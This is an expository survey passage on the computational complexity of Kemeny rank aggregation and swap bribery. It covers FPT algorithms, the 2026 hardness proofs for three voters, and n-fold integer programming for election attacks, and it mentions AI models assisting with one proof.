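| smallest majority on any pair, as a share of the voters | polynomial above two thirds, NP-hard at two thirds |
| k, the lowest score | FPT |
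| δ, largest distance between two votes | FPT |
| d, average distance between two votes, rounded up | FPT, 16^d times a polynomial |
| unanimity width, a measure of how far the unanimous judgements are from a full ranking | FPT |

### Few candidates

The obvious method tries all m! rankings. Lindner and Rothe describe a faster one that finds the best ranking for every subset of the candidates, starting with the smallest. To rank a subset, the algorithm tries each member in first place and puts the best ranking of the others, which it has already computed, underneath. This works because the number of disagreements with voters over the first-placed candidate depends only on which candidates are ranked below it, not on their order.

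In the example above, the best ranking of b, c and d is b > c > d, with 2 disagreements. Putting a on top adds 2 more, because voter 3 prefers both b and c to a, for a total of 4. The best rankings that start with b, c and d have 5, 6 and 11 disagreements respectively, so a comes first.

There are 2^m subsets, and the running time is about 2^m · m² · n. For m = 10, the algorithm handles 1,024 subsets instead of 3,628,800 rankings. The number of voters hardly matters, since the algorithm uses only the number of voters who prefer each candidate to each other one. It also doesn't use Lenstra's theorem on integer programming. Bredereck and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because many other voting problems with few candidates are known to be in FPT only through that theorem.

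### Few voters

With one voter, that voter's ranking is optimal. With two voters, either voter's ranking is optimal. Any ranking disagrees with exactly one voter on each pair the two order differently, so a ranking is optimal if it keeps the order of every pair on which they agree, as both voters' rankings do.

In 2001, Cynthia Dwork, Ravi Kumar, Moni Naor and Dandapani Sivakumar proved that the problem is NP-hard for four voters and for every larger even number. It is therefore para-NP-hard for n, which was a setback for their application, merging search engine results, where n is small. They left the case of three voters open.

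*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) explains why hardness was more difficult to prove for odd numbers of voters. If each head-to-head contest is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, finding a Kemeny ranking means reversing arrows of the smallest total margin so that no cycle remains. With an even number of voters, contests can be tied, and a tied pair has no arrow, so a hardness proof can start from almost any network of arrows. With an odd number, every two candidates have an arrow between them, and the proof must account for all the extra arrows. Whether the problem is NP-hard for these complete networks, known as tournaments, was an open question from 1992 until Noga Alon proved in 2006 that it is. Vincent Conitzer then found a more explicit proof, and in 2019 Georg Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven voters can produce the tournaments in a slight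 variant of Conitzer's proof.

Adding two voters with opposite rankings changes no margin, so hardness for n voters implies hardness for n + 2. After 2019, only the cases of three and five voters remained open. Peters settled both in July 2026 by proving hardness for three. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026), published the same month, gives an independent proof.

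### The reduction to three voters

Peters reduces from Max Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that at least a given number of edges run between the groups. The reduction turns the graph into an election in which every head-to-head contest ends 2–1. Every margin is therefore 1, so a ranking's Kemeny score is a constant plus the number of majorities it overturns.

Each vertex becomes six blocks of candidates, A to F, with M candidates per block, where M is a very large number. An optimal ranking can keep the members of a block together, so we can treat the block as a single candidate. The three voters rank the blocks of a vertex as follows:

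| Voter | Order of the six blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A E F B C D |
| 2 | B D F A C E |
| 3 | C D E A B F |

As a result, each block beats all the later ones in alphabetical order, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. These majorities contain three cycles, no two of which share a contest: A beats B, B beats D and D beats A; B beats C, C beats E and E beats B; C beats D, D beats F and F beats C. A ranking must break each cycle, so it overturns at least three contests between blocks. Only two of the 720 orders overturn exactly three: A B C D E F, which stands for "left", and D A E B F C, which stands for "right". Overturning a fourth contest would add another M² disagreements, more than a ranking could save elsewhere, so an optimal ranking puts every vertex on one side or the other.

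The construction must still reward the ranking for each edge that crosses from left to right. Peters numbers the vertices and lets all blocks of a lower-numbered vertex beat all blocks of a higher-numbered one, so that an optimal ranking lists the vertices in order. He then adds two single candidates, ℓ and r, for each edge. ℓ loses to block A of the edge's lower-numbered end and beats that vertex's other five blocks. If that vertex is on the left, ℓ fits between A and B without overturning any of these contests. If it is on the right, its order begins with D A, so ℓ is either below D, which it beats, or above A, which beats it, and either way the ranking overturns M contests. At the higher-numbered end, ℓ loses to every block except F, with the same effect. Peters chooses the contests with the remaining vertices so that the two ends are otherwise equally good places for ℓ and every other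 place is worse.

So ℓ costs M disagreements less if at least one end of the edge is on the left. Similarly, r costs M less if at least one end is on the right. Apart from a fixed amount for each edge, the costs in units of M are:

| Ends of the edge | Cost of ℓ | Cost of r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| one left, one right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both right | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each edge that crosses the cut lowers the score by M. The contests among the edge candidates contribute less than M in total, so the lowest score determines the largest cut.

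Three voters can also produce the contests of ℓ and r. Voters 1 and 3 list the vertices in ascending order, and voter 2 lists them in descending order. Voter 1 inserts ℓ and r at the lower-numbered end of the edge, voter 3 at the higher-numbered end, and voter 2 at a vertex halfway between. At each of these three vertices, the voter who inserted ℓ and r there decides their contests with that vertex's blocks, because the other two voters cancel each other out.

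OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction in about four hours, building on its earlier reduction for five voters. Peters simplified the new reduction with help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Peters and Claude models formalized the proof in Lean.

Madarasi's proof also starts from Max Cut and uses two orders of six blocks for the two sides. It further shows that deciding whether a given candidate comes first in some Kemeny ranking is complete for a class above NP, even with three voters. This class contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with one batch of questions to a solver for NP problems. Checking whether a proposed ranking is optimal is also hard (coNP-complete), so a losing candidate who suspects a miscount has no quick general way to check the result.

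All these results concern the exact optimum, and getting close is much easier. With n voters, the best of their own rankings has a score at most 2 − 2/n times the lowest possible. With three voters, that is at most a third too high.

### Two-thirds agreement

In the hard elections with three voters, exactly two thirds of the voters agree on each pair. Madarasi showed that two thirds is the threshold for any fixed number of voters n ≥ 3. If, for each pair of candidates, at least s voters agree on the order, the problem is easy when 3s > 2n and NP-hard when 3s ≤ 2n. With 100 voters, the problem is easy if at least 67 agree on each pair, but NP-hard if only 66 are guaranteed to agree.

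The easy half follows from a short counting argument. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so each of the n voters agrees with at most two of these majorities. The three majorities therefore contain at most 2n votes in total, and they cannot all be larger than 2n/3. So if the majority on every pair is larger than 2n/3, there are no cycles, and the majorities form the unique Kemeny ranking.

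Agreement as a percentage is thus an all-or-nothing parameter. This is less strange if we count disagreements instead. When three voters split 2–1 on every pair of candidates, two of the three pairs of voters disagree about each pair of candidates. On average, two voters therefore disagree on two thirds of all pairs of candidates, the maximum for three rankings. With 100 candidates, that is an average of 3,300 disagreements between two voters. The hardness proofs therefore leave room for fast algorithms when the number of disagreements is small.

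### Similar votes

The first measure of disagreement is the lowest score k itself. If all voters order a pair in the same way, every Kemeny ranking keeps that order. For a disputed pair, an algorithm can try both orders. Each order adds at least 1 to the score, so the algorithm makes at most k such choices, and there are at most 2^k combinations. With three or more voters, one of the two orders adds at least 2, which lowers the bound to about 1.618^k. Considering several candidates at a time lowers it further. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (Bredereck, 2009) gives a bound of about 1.508^k using groups of four, and Narges Simjour reached 1.403^k at about the same time.

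Unfortunately, k grows with the number of voters. The distance between two votes is at most the sum of their distances from the Kemeny ranking, so k is at least n/2 times the average distance between votes. If there are 200 votes and two votes differ on three pairs of candidates on average, k is at least 300 and 1.403^k is at least about 10^44.

The largest distance between two votes, δ, does not have this defect. Lindner and Rothe describe an algorithm for it that moves down the ranking and considers the possible orders of the candidates who compete for one stretch of places. Up to 3δ + 1 candidates can compete for a stretch, so the running time contains the factor (3δ + 1)! · δ · log δ. This factor is 49,816,166,400 for δ = 4 and about 2.4 × 10^14 for δ = 5. Going by these bounds, at δ = 4 the algorithm is faster than the subset algorithm only when there are more than 30 candidates.

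The average distance gives a much better bound. Betzler, Fellows and colleagues proved in *Computing Kemeny Rankings, Parameterized by the Average KT-Distance* that the problem can be solved in 16^d times polynomial time, where d is the average distance rounded up. For d = 4, the exponential factor is 65,536. In addition, d is never larger than the maximum distance δ. A single eccentric voter can make δ large but has little effect on d when there are many voters.

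The argument has three steps.

1. In a Kemeny ranking, every candidate is fewer than d places from their average position in the votes. A candidate who is x places higher or lower in one ranking than in another accounts for at least x disagreements between them. If someone were d or more places from their average position, the score would be at least n · d. But some voter's own ranking has a score of at most (n − 1) · d, so the ranking would not be optimal.
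2. Fewer than 4d candidates can occupy any given place. Their average positions are all fewer than d places away from it, so in the Kemeny ranking itself they are all fewer than 2d places away, and there are only 4d − 1 such places.
3. The algorithm fills the ranking from the top. At each place, it knows that candidates with much higher average positions are already in the ranking and that those with much lower ones are not. For the fewer than 4d candidates in between, it has to remember who is already in. This gives at most 2^(4d) = 16^d possibilities.

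The third step applies the subset algorithm again, this time to a window that moves down the ranking. In the example with four candidates, the three distances are 1, 3 and 4, so d = 3, and the bound of 4,096 is worse than trying all 24 rankings. The bound would still be 4,096 with 400 candidates if d stayed at 3, but two voters would then disagree on average on at most three of 79,800 pairs. This is plausible for nearly identical lists but unlikely in a contested election.

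*Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2010) improved the dependence on the score to 2^O(√OPT), where OPT is the cost of the optimal ranking. The paper bounds OPT by the number of pairs of candidates, so OPT must be the cost per voter, k/n. Since k/n is at most the average distance d, the running time is also 2^O(√d), which is much smaller than 16^d for large d. *Diversity in Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (Arrighi, Fernau and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that, even for four voters, no algorithm runs in 2^o(√k) or 2^o(m) steps unless ETH fails. Because ETH was refuted in October 2026, as described in the first section, this proof no longer rules out such algorithms.

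Arrighi and colleagues use a parameter that depends on where the disagreements are. In their network, two candidates are linked if the voters don't all rank them in the same order. The unanimity width is the pathwidth of this network, which measures how far the network is from a simple chain. De, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, show with small examples how much the unanimity width can differ from the average distance. If one voter ranks a > b > c > d > … and another swaps a with b, c with d and so on, then with 100 candidates they disagree on 50 pairs, and 16^50 steps are too many to be practical. But the election splits into 50 separate questions about two candidates each, so the unanimity width is only 1.

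De and colleagues also look for more than one Kemeny ranking. If an election has only two voters and their rankings are opposite, every ranking is a Kemeny ranking, and somebody who needs a balanced shortlist may want to choose among several. They show that an algorithm can find any desired number of different Kemeny rankings, up to the number that exist, with exponential factors of 2^m, 2^k or 16^d, so finding several is not much slower than finding one.

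### Removing candidates who are easy to place

A kernel for Kemeny's rule would have to bound both the number of candidates and the number of voters. Bredereck and colleagues explain that, for the average distance d, researchers have bounded only the number of candidates m, but that this is still useful. This result is a partial kernel, in which a polynomial-time procedure bounds only one quantity and the problem must be in FPT for that quantity. Here the procedure can bound m by a constant times d.

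The idea resembles Madarasi's boundary, but applies to one candidate at a time. Suppose that, in each contest between candidate c and another candidate, at least three quarters of the voters agree. If x beats c and c beats y, then at least half of all voters rank x above c and c above y, and so x above y. The candidates who beat c can therefore all go above c, and the others below, without overturning any majority. This fixes c's position and splits the election into two smaller ones.

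Each remaining candidate belongs to at least one pair with a majority below three quarters. Two voters drawn at random disagree on such a pair with probability greater than 2 · ¼ · ¾ = 3/8, so each such pair adds more than 3/8 to the average distance d. There are therefore fewer than 8d/3 such pairs, involving fewer than 16d/3 candidates. For d = 3, at most 15 candidates remain, however many there were at the start.

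The subset algorithm can then solve the reduced instance. Its bound of 2^(16d/3), about 40^d, is worse than 16^d, but the reduction is fast and can precede any other method. In 2014, Bredereck and colleagues left open whether a similar procedure could also keep the number of voters polynomial in d.

### Kemeny rankings of real data

Bredereck's 2009 study was an early test of these algorithms, using C++ implementations on sports results and web searches. For the Formula One seasons from 1961 to 2008, each race was a vote and each driver a candidate. The subset algorithm solved almost all the seasons within a few hours. The algorithms that branch on disputed pairs did not finish within three hours on many of them, because 90 to 100% of the pairs were disputed. For the 2006 season, in which 18 drivers took part in every race, the Kemeny ranking and the official points table have the same top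 three. Further down, the Kemeny ranking places Scott Speed, who scored no points, ahead of Mark Webber, who scored seven.

For web searches, the subset algorithm was often slower than branching on small groups of candidates. Bredereck merged the results of four search engines, which agreed with one another on about half or more of the pairs. For "cheese", which gave 18 candidates, the subset algorithm took more than 200 seconds, while branching on groups of four took 0.29 seconds. For "classical guitar", branching on groups of four took 105 seconds, and on groups of five 0.04 seconds. A small m helped with the racing drivers and low disagreement helped with the web pages, but the programs could handle at most about 30 candidates.

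Five years later, Bredereck and colleagues reported that integer programming is much more efficient in practice, although its guaranteed running time is far worse. It uses one yes-or-no variable for each pair of candidates. Used alone, it too becomes slow and unpredictable from about 100 candidates, so *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) presents ways to shrink the problem first.

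Their method finds pairs of candidates whose order is certain. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but some ranking has y above x, with a group Z of candidates in between. We might improve the ranking by moving y down to just below x, or x up to just above y. Either move gains the margin of x over y, but may lose support in contests with members of Z. If the margin is so large that, for every possible Z, at least one move improves the ranking, then x is above y in every Kemeny ranking. Each settled pair limits which candidates can be between other pairs, so the method repeats the test until it settles no more pairs. An extended version also settles pairs whose order holds in only some Kemeny rankings. The method then divides the candidates into blocks whose order is certain, and an integer program ranks the candidates within each block separately.

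Phung and Hamel tested this on artificial elections with 500 candidates and 10 voters, whose votes are noisy copies of one ranking. A noise level of 0 would give identical votes and a level of 1 completely random ones. The table shows averages over 100 elections for the extended version:

| Noise level | Pairs settled | Largest block, from majorities alone | Largest block, after settling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
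| 0.75 | 99.8% | 27 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 99.5% | 206 | 39 |
| 0.90 | 98.7% | 484 | 155 |
| 0.95 | 95.0% | 500 | 498 |

The share of settled pairs is a poor measure of how much of the problem remains. At the highest noise level, the method settles 95% of the pairs but still leaves almost all the candidates in one block, because a few unsettled pairs are enough to merge the blocks.

They also tested the method on more than 5,000 real elections with at least 20 candidates from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. On a laptop, it solved all but four within five minutes each. For one group of 600 elections, with about 300 candidates on average, a standard solver working on blocks derived from the majorities alone needed about 27 seconds per election to set up and solve the integer programs. The new method's total time was about half a second per election.

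The parameterized bounds explain only part of this success. When the largest block has 12 candidates, the subset algorithm would also be practical. But in the group with the most candidates and the noisiest votes, the largest block still had 225 candidates on average. The integer program solved these elections in about a second, whereas the subset algorithm would need at least 2^225 steps.

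## Dodgson's rule and swap bribery: elections with few candidates

When an election has few candidates, the standard algorithms for Dodgson's rule need integer programming, unlike the subset algorithm for finding a Kemeny ranking. A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest total number of swaps of adjacent candidates in the votes that makes the candidate the Condorcet winner. Swap bribery generalizes this task. Each swap has a price, and the briber wants a particular candidate to win under a given voting rule at the lowest total cost.

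### Counting swaps

In the thirteen-voter election of the first section, candidate a beats b by 7 to 6 but loses to c by 5 to 8. To become the Condorcet winner, a needs two more votes against c. Swaps that don't involve a have no effect on a's contests, so the only thing to decide for each voter is how many places a moves up:

| Ranking | Voters | a moves up one place | a moves up two places |
|---|---|---|---|
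| a > b > c | 5 | impossible | impossible |
| b > c > a | 4 | gains a vote against c | gains a vote against c and b |
| c > a > b | 2 | gains a vote against c | impossible |
| c > b > a | 2 | gains a vote against b | gains a vote against b and c |

Moving a up one place in two of the b > c > a votes is enough to make a the Condorcet winner, and a single swap is not, so a's Dodgson score is 2. Using the c > b > a votes would take more swaps, because a must pass b before reaching c and needs no more votes against b. With many candidates, each move gains votes against a different combination of rivals, so choosing the moves becomes a version of the lobby's problem of finding voters who complement one another.

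In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick wrote this task as an integer linear program whose number of variables does not depend on the number of voters. As in the program for lobbying, voters with the same ranking form one group. Let x(i, j) be the number of voters with ranking i in whose votes the candidate moves up j places. For candidate a, the program minimizes

x(bca, 1) + 2·x(bca, 2) + x(cab, 1) + x(cba, 1) + 2·x(cba, 2)

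subject to

x(bca, 1) + x(bca, 2) + x(cab, 1) + x(cba, 2) ≥ 2,

and the variables of each group, including those for moving zero places, must add up to the size of the group. In the general form that Bredereck and colleagues give in their 2014 list of challenges, the program minimizes the sum of j · x(i, j) under two kinds of constraint:

- for every ranking i, the sum of x(i, j) over all j equals N(i), the number of voters with that ranking;
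- for every other candidate y, the sum of e(i, j, y) · x(i, j) is at least d(y).

Here d(y) is the number of votes the candidate still needs against y. The constant e(i, j, y) is 1 if moving the candidate up j places in ranking i gains a vote against y, and 0 otherwise.

There are m! rankings and at most m moves in each, so the program has at most m · m! variables: 18 for three candidates, 96 for four and 600 for five. Lenstra's theorem then puts the problem in FPT for m. His algorithm uses the fact that the constraints describe a region that is either thick enough to contain a point with whole-number coordinates, or so flat in some direction that a few parallel slices cover all such points. In the second case, the algorithm searches each slice, which has one dimension fewer. The number of slices depends only on the number of variables.

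The guarantee on running time is very weak. *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) gives the bound, with later improvements, as v^(2.5v + o(v)) times the length of the input, where v is the number of whole-number variables. For 600 variables, v^(2.5v) is about 10^4,167. Since v grows like m!, the bound is doubly exponential in m.

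The program is hard only because its variables must be whole numbers. If they could be fractions, so that half a voter could move, linear programming would solve it in polynomial time, even with many candidates. In the example, b has a Dodgson score of 1, but if we replace each voter with 1,000 copies, b needs only 501 swaps, about half a swap per copy of the election. Because of such rounding, copying every voter the same number of times can change who wins under Dodgson's rule. The social choice theorist H. Peyton Young called this an "absurdity", as Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) recall in *Continuous Computational Social Choice*. Allowing fractions gives a sensible voting rule that avoids this defect and whose winners are easy to compute.

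### Putting prices on swaps

In the first model of bribery, from 2006, the briber pays a voter once and can then rewrite the whole vote. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, by Piotr Faliszewski, Edith Hemaspaandra and Lane Hemaspaandra, uses Lenstra's theorem to show that this kind of bribery is easy with few candidates if all voters charge the same price. But a voter may be willing to swap their second and third choices but not to give up their favourite. *Swap Bribery*, by Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009), therefore lets prices depend on the change. Listing a price for each of the m! possible rankings of m candidates would be impractical, so each voter has a price for every pair of candidates, which the briber pays to swap those two when they are next to each other in the vote.

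Suppose the briber wants a to be the Condorcet winner of the thirteen-voter election. Each b > c > a voter charges 4 for swapping c and a, and each c > a > b voter charges 5. Each c > b > a voter charges 9 for putting a above b, but only 1 for swapping c and b and 2 for swapping c and a. Making a win with two swaps costs at least 8, but the briber can do it with four swaps for 6. In each of two c > b > a votes, the briber swaps c and b and then c and a, which gives b > a > c for 3 and gains a one of the two votes it needs. When swaps have prices, moving other candidates out of the way can therefore lower the total cost, whereas it never helps in computing a Dodgson score.

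Elkind and colleagues proved that the cheapest way to turn one ranking into another is easy to find. The briber has to swap every pair of candidates that the two rankings order differently, and never needs to swap any other pair. As long as the rankings differ, some such pair is adjacent, so the briber can always make another of the required swaps. The total price is the sum of the prices of these pairs, whatever the order of the swaps. A standard network-flow algorithm finds the cheapest way to turn all the votes into a given collection of votes by matching each voter to a ranking in that collection.

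When the number of candidates, m, is fixed, a simple algorithm lists every possible collection of n votes, keeps those in which the preferred candidate wins, and computes the cheapest way to change the original votes into each. There are at most n^(m!) collections, so for common voting rules the problem is in XP when parameterized by m. With three candidates and 13 voters there are only 8,568 collections, but with four candidates and 1,000 voters there are about 5 × 10^46.

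Swap bribery is also at least as hard as deciding whether a given candidate could still win when some voters have ranked only some of the candidates. To turn this question into swap bribery, we fill in the missing comparisons arbitrarily, make them free to reverse, and charge 1 for reversing any other. The candidate can still win exactly if a bribery with a budget of zero succeeds. This question about incomplete ballots is NP-hard for many rules. For those rules, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for swap bribery can guarantee a cost within even a factor of a million of the optimum, because it would have to find a free bribery whenever one exists.

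### Uniform prices

*Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Swap Bribery* (Dorn and Schlotter, 2010) extends the 1989 program to replace the XP algorithm with an FPT one. Because a vote can now change in any way, the program has one variable for each ordered pair of different rankings, counting the voters who move from the first to the second. With m candidates, there are m!(m! − 1) variables, or 14,280 for five candidates.

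The voting rule must also be describable by linear inequalities. Under Borda, a candidate wins exactly if their total score is at least as large as each rival's, and each total is a linear function of the numbers of voters who hold each ranking. Some rules need several systems of inequalities, and the algorithm tries each. Under Bucklin's rule, for example, officials count first places, then first and second places, and so on until some candidate has the support of more than half the voters. Dorn and Schlotter write one system for each round in which this could happen. Copeland's rule, maximin and ranked pairs also have such descriptions.

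Dorn and Schlotter stated their theorem for all prices, but the program treats voters with the same ranking as interchangeable, so it works only if those voters charge the same prices. Later papers therefore credit Dorn and Schlotter only with the case of uniform prices, in which swapping two given candidates costs the same in every vote. The running time is again doubly exponential in m.

### Why individual prices are harder

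In 2014 Bredereck and colleagues made the remaining case, bribery with individual prices, one of their nine challenges. Researchers knew that the standard bribery problems with such prices were in XP for m, but not whether they were in FPT or W[1]-hard. Another challenge was to replace Lenstra's theorem with more direct algorithms.

If the briber pays each voter a flat fee, voters with the same ranking can still be grouped, even when their fees differ. Suppose three such voters charge 1, 4 and 9. A briber who needs x of them takes the cheapest, so the cost is 1, 5 or 14 for x = 1, 2 or 3. Bredereck and colleagues showed in 2017 how to include such costs. Lenstra's theorem allows any number of additional fractional variables, because only the whole-number variables affect the exponential part of the running time. The program therefore keeps x as a whole number and writes it as the sum of three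 fractional variables between 0 and 1, which cost 1, 4 and 9 per unit. The cheapest solution fills them in order of price. This result settled a family of problems that had been open for almost ten years.

In swap bribery, however, there may be no voter who is cheapest for every swap. Suppose two voters both rank a > b > c. The first charges 1 for swapping a and b and 8 for swapping b and c, while the second charges 2 and 3. If one vote must become b > a > c and the other a > c > b, the total is 4 when the first voter swaps a and b, but 10 when the second voter does. The price therefore depends on which voters make each swap as well as how many do.

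Fractional variables can also handle swap bribery, which Bredereck and colleagues thought was out of reach of their technique. One whole-number variable for each of the m! rankings gives the number of voters who should end up with that ranking, and fractional variables assign individual voters to rankings at each voter's own prices. Once the totals are whole numbers, this assignment is a transportation problem, which always has a cheapest solution without fractions. Elkind and colleagues solved the same step with network flows. Since there are only m! whole-number variables, Lenstra's theorem gives an FPT algorithm for every rule that Dorn and Schlotter's inequalities describe, although its running time is still doubly exponential in m.

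### One block for each voter

The published answer to the challenge is much faster as m grows. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018), in *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, do not group the voters at all. They give each voter a separate block of variables, so the number of variables grows with n and Lenstra's theorem is of no use. Instead they use the fact that the blocks have almost nothing to do with one another. The constraints have this pattern, where D and A stand for small tables of coefficients:

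| | Variables of voter 1 | Variables of voter 2 | … | Variables of voter n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins the election | D | D | … | D |
| Ballot of voter 1 | A | 0 | … | 0 |
| Ballot of voter 2 | 0 | A | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| Ballot of voter n | 0 | 0 | … | A |

A program of this form is an n-fold integer program. The variables in a voter's block give each candidate's position in the voter's new ranking and record which pairs the briber has swapped. The constraints in A apply to each voter separately and force the positions to form a ranking and the recorded swaps to match it. The constraints in D sum over all voters. For Borda, they require the preferred candidate's total score to be larger than each rival's.

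All voters must have the same A and D, but their prices and original rankings can differ. Prices appear only in the cost that the program minimizes, and original rankings appear only as constants on the right-hand sides of the constraints. These costs and constants can vary from block to block.

The algorithm, by Raymond Hemmecke, Shmuel Onn and Lyubov Romanchuk, improves a solution step by step. If a bribery is not the cheapest possible, changing how it treats a limited number of voters can make it cheaper while keeping all the constraints satisfied. This limit depends only on A and D. To find such a change, the algorithm goes through the voters one at a time and keeps a record of how much the sums in D have shifted. The shifts stay small, so there are few cases to record.

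If A and D have at most t columns, A has p rows, D has r rows and no coefficient is larger than Δ, the running time is Δ^O(trp + t²p) times the cube of the number of blocks, times the length of the numbers in the input. Knop and colleagues kept t, p, r and Δ at O(m²), so the exponent is O(m⁶) and the total running time is 2^O(m⁶ log m) · s³, where s is the size of the input.

For many rules, the algorithm must first guess part of the outcome. Under Copeland's rule, it tries every combination of wins, losses and draws in the head-to-head contests and solves one program for each. Under maximin, it guesses the preferred candidate's score and, for each rival, an opponent against whom that rival does worse than that score, which increases s³ to s⁴. Kemeny's rule requires far more computation. Its program compares the best ranking that puts the preferred candidate first against every ranking that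 doesn't, and the exponent grows with (m!)⁶.

The same program covers many other problems. When every price is 1 and the goal is to make a candidate the Condorcet winner, it computes Dodgson scores, for which earlier algorithms were all doubly exponential. If each block also has a switch that turns a voter on or off, the program handles adding and deleting voters. But "single-exponential" describes only the rate of growth. Even if the constant hidden in the O is 1, the bound for five candidates is about 2^36,000.

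### Faster integer programs and missing lower bounds

Most later progress has been in how the running time depends on the number of voters. According to *New Algorithm for Combinatorial n-folds and Applications* (2024), the best known algorithm for n-fold programs, by Jana Cslovjecsek and colleagues, runs in time nearly linear in the number of blocks. Applied to the program above, it reduces the dependence on the number of voters from cubic to nearly linear, but the factor 2^O(m⁶ log m) remains. *An Algorithmic Theory of Integer Programming* (2019) gives an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps no longer grows with the size of the prices. *Equitable Connected Partition and Structural Parameters Revisited* (2024) uses a version of n-fold programs in which even A and D may differ from block to block.

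The exponent in m falls when there are few types of voter, where a type is a combination of ranking and price list. *Combinatorial n-fold Integer Programming and Applications* (2017) gives an integer program with one block of m! variables per type. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich build on it in *A Unifying Framework for Manipulation Problems* (2018) and report running times of m^O(m²) · log n for Borda and m^O(m⁴) · log n for Copeland. The exponents differ because describing Borda takes m − 1 inequalities, while describing Copeland takes about m².

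*A Simple Algorithm for Combinatorial n-Fold ILPs Using the Steinitz Lemma* (Jain and Seetharaman, July 2025) gives a more direct algorithm for programs of this kind, which is also faster for some of them. By the Steinitz lemma, short vectors that sum to zero can always be ordered so that every partial sum is short, so an algorithm can build a solution piece by piece and track only small running totals. *Approximation algorithms for integer programming with resource augmentation* (Brinkop, 2025) instead gains speed by allowing solutions that slightly violate the constraints. This is less useful in elections, because a candidate who is one vote short loses.

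Nobody has shown that the exponents have to be this large. Knop and colleagues hoped for matching lower bounds based on the exponential time hypothesis (see the first section) and conjectured that swap bribery under Kemeny's rule requires doubly exponential time. *Tight Lower Bounds for Block-Structured Integer Programs* (Hunkenschröder, Klein and colleagues, 2024) proves that the known algorithms for two wider classes of block programs are nearly optimal if the hypothesis holds. Its bounds on the size of the improvement steps don't depend on the hypothesis, but they limit only the step-by-step method, and a different method might be faster.

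### Bribery when the winner is hard to compute

Dodgson's rule is one of the hardest cases for swap bribery. Even without bribery, deciding whether a candidate is a Dodgson winner is complete for the same class above NP as deciding whether a candidate comes first in some Kemeny ranking. After a bribery, the preferred candidate must be able to become the Condorcet winner with some number of swaps, and no rival may be able to do so with fewer. The second condition covers all possible sets of swaps, so a list of inequalities like the one for Borda's rule does not express it. An earlier paper claimed to cover Dodgson's rule with ordinary integer programs, but Knop and colleagues argue that the claim was unfounded.

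They solve the problem for uniform prices. They write the winning condition as a formula of the form "there is a change such that for all other changes …" and prove that deciding such formulas is fixed-parameter tractable when the formula is short and its numbers are small. The same method works for Young's rule, which elects the candidate who can become the Condorcet winner after the fewest deletions of voters. They leave the case of individual prices open for both rules.

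### How far the approach reaches

For most other rules, few candidates make almost every standard form of attack tractable. Yang (2014), in *Election Attacks with Few Candidates*, proves this for a large class called generalized scoring rules. Under such a rule, each vote adds points to several running totals, and the winner depends only on how the totals compare with each other. The class includes Borda, Copeland, maximin, Bucklin, ranked pairs and several rules that eliminate candidates in rounds. Borda has one total per candidate, so five candidates give ten pairs of totals. In each pair, the first total can be larger than, smaller than or equal to the second, so there are at most 3^10 = 59,049 patterns. The algorithm goes through the patterns in which the preferred candidate wins and uses an integer program to check whether the attack can produce each one.

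Yang's theorem covers manipulation, bribery with equal prices and all 22 standard types of control. Attacks on the list of candidates are easier to handle because an algorithm can try every possible list. To prevent a candidate from winning, the algorithm can try to make each of the others win in turn. The assumption of few candidates is realistic for only some elections. Of the 14 sets of real election data in PrefLib at the time, five had fewer than ten candidates.

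Schulze's rule, which Debian, the Wikimedia Foundation and several Pirate Parties use, needs a more careful argument. It compares chains of victories, where the strength of a chain is its smallest margin. In the thirteen-voter election, a beats b by 1, b beats c by 5 and c beats a by 3. So b reaches a through c with strength 3, while a reaches b with strength 1. Candidate b also has a stronger chain to c than c has to b, so b wins.

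An algorithm cannot try all possible margins, because their number grows with the number of voters. In *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012) give an algorithm that instead tries all possible reasons for a victory. For example, b may win against a because b has the chain through c, and a's victory over b is no larger than either victory in that chain. Such a reason compares margins without specifying their sizes, so the number of reasons depends only on m. For each reason, an integer program checks whether the attack can make it true.

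They treated ranked pairs the same way. This rule accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Other researchers had recommended it over Schulze's rule because more attacks on it are NP-hard. With few candidates, this advantage largely disappears, since the same attacks are fixed-parameter tractable under both rules.

All these results assume that votes count equally and that voters do not influence one another. With weighted votes, such attacks are typically NP-hard even for a small fixed number of candidates. *Shift Bribery over Social Networks* (2025) studies a version with a network of voters and gives a reduction, using only two candidates, from a form of Dominating Set, so limiting the number of candidates does not help there. The network can link any voter to any other, so it doesn't fit into separate blocks.

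### Many candidates: swap bribery under d-approval

The number of candidates matters so much because, without a bound on it, swap bribery is hard even in very small settings. Researchers have studied this most closely for d-approval, where each voter's top d candidates get one point each:

| Setting | Complexity of swap bribery under d-approval |
|---|---|
| d = 1 or d = m − 1 | polynomial |
| any d, every swap costs 1 | polynomial |
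| fixed d ≥ 2, every swap costs 1 or 1 + ε | NP-complete, and W[1]-hard for the budget |
| fixed d, parameter n | FPT |
| any d, one voter | NP-complete, and W[1]-hard for d |
| any d, parameters n and budget, every swap costs at least 1 | FPT, with a kernel of polynomial size |
| any d, parameter m | FPT |

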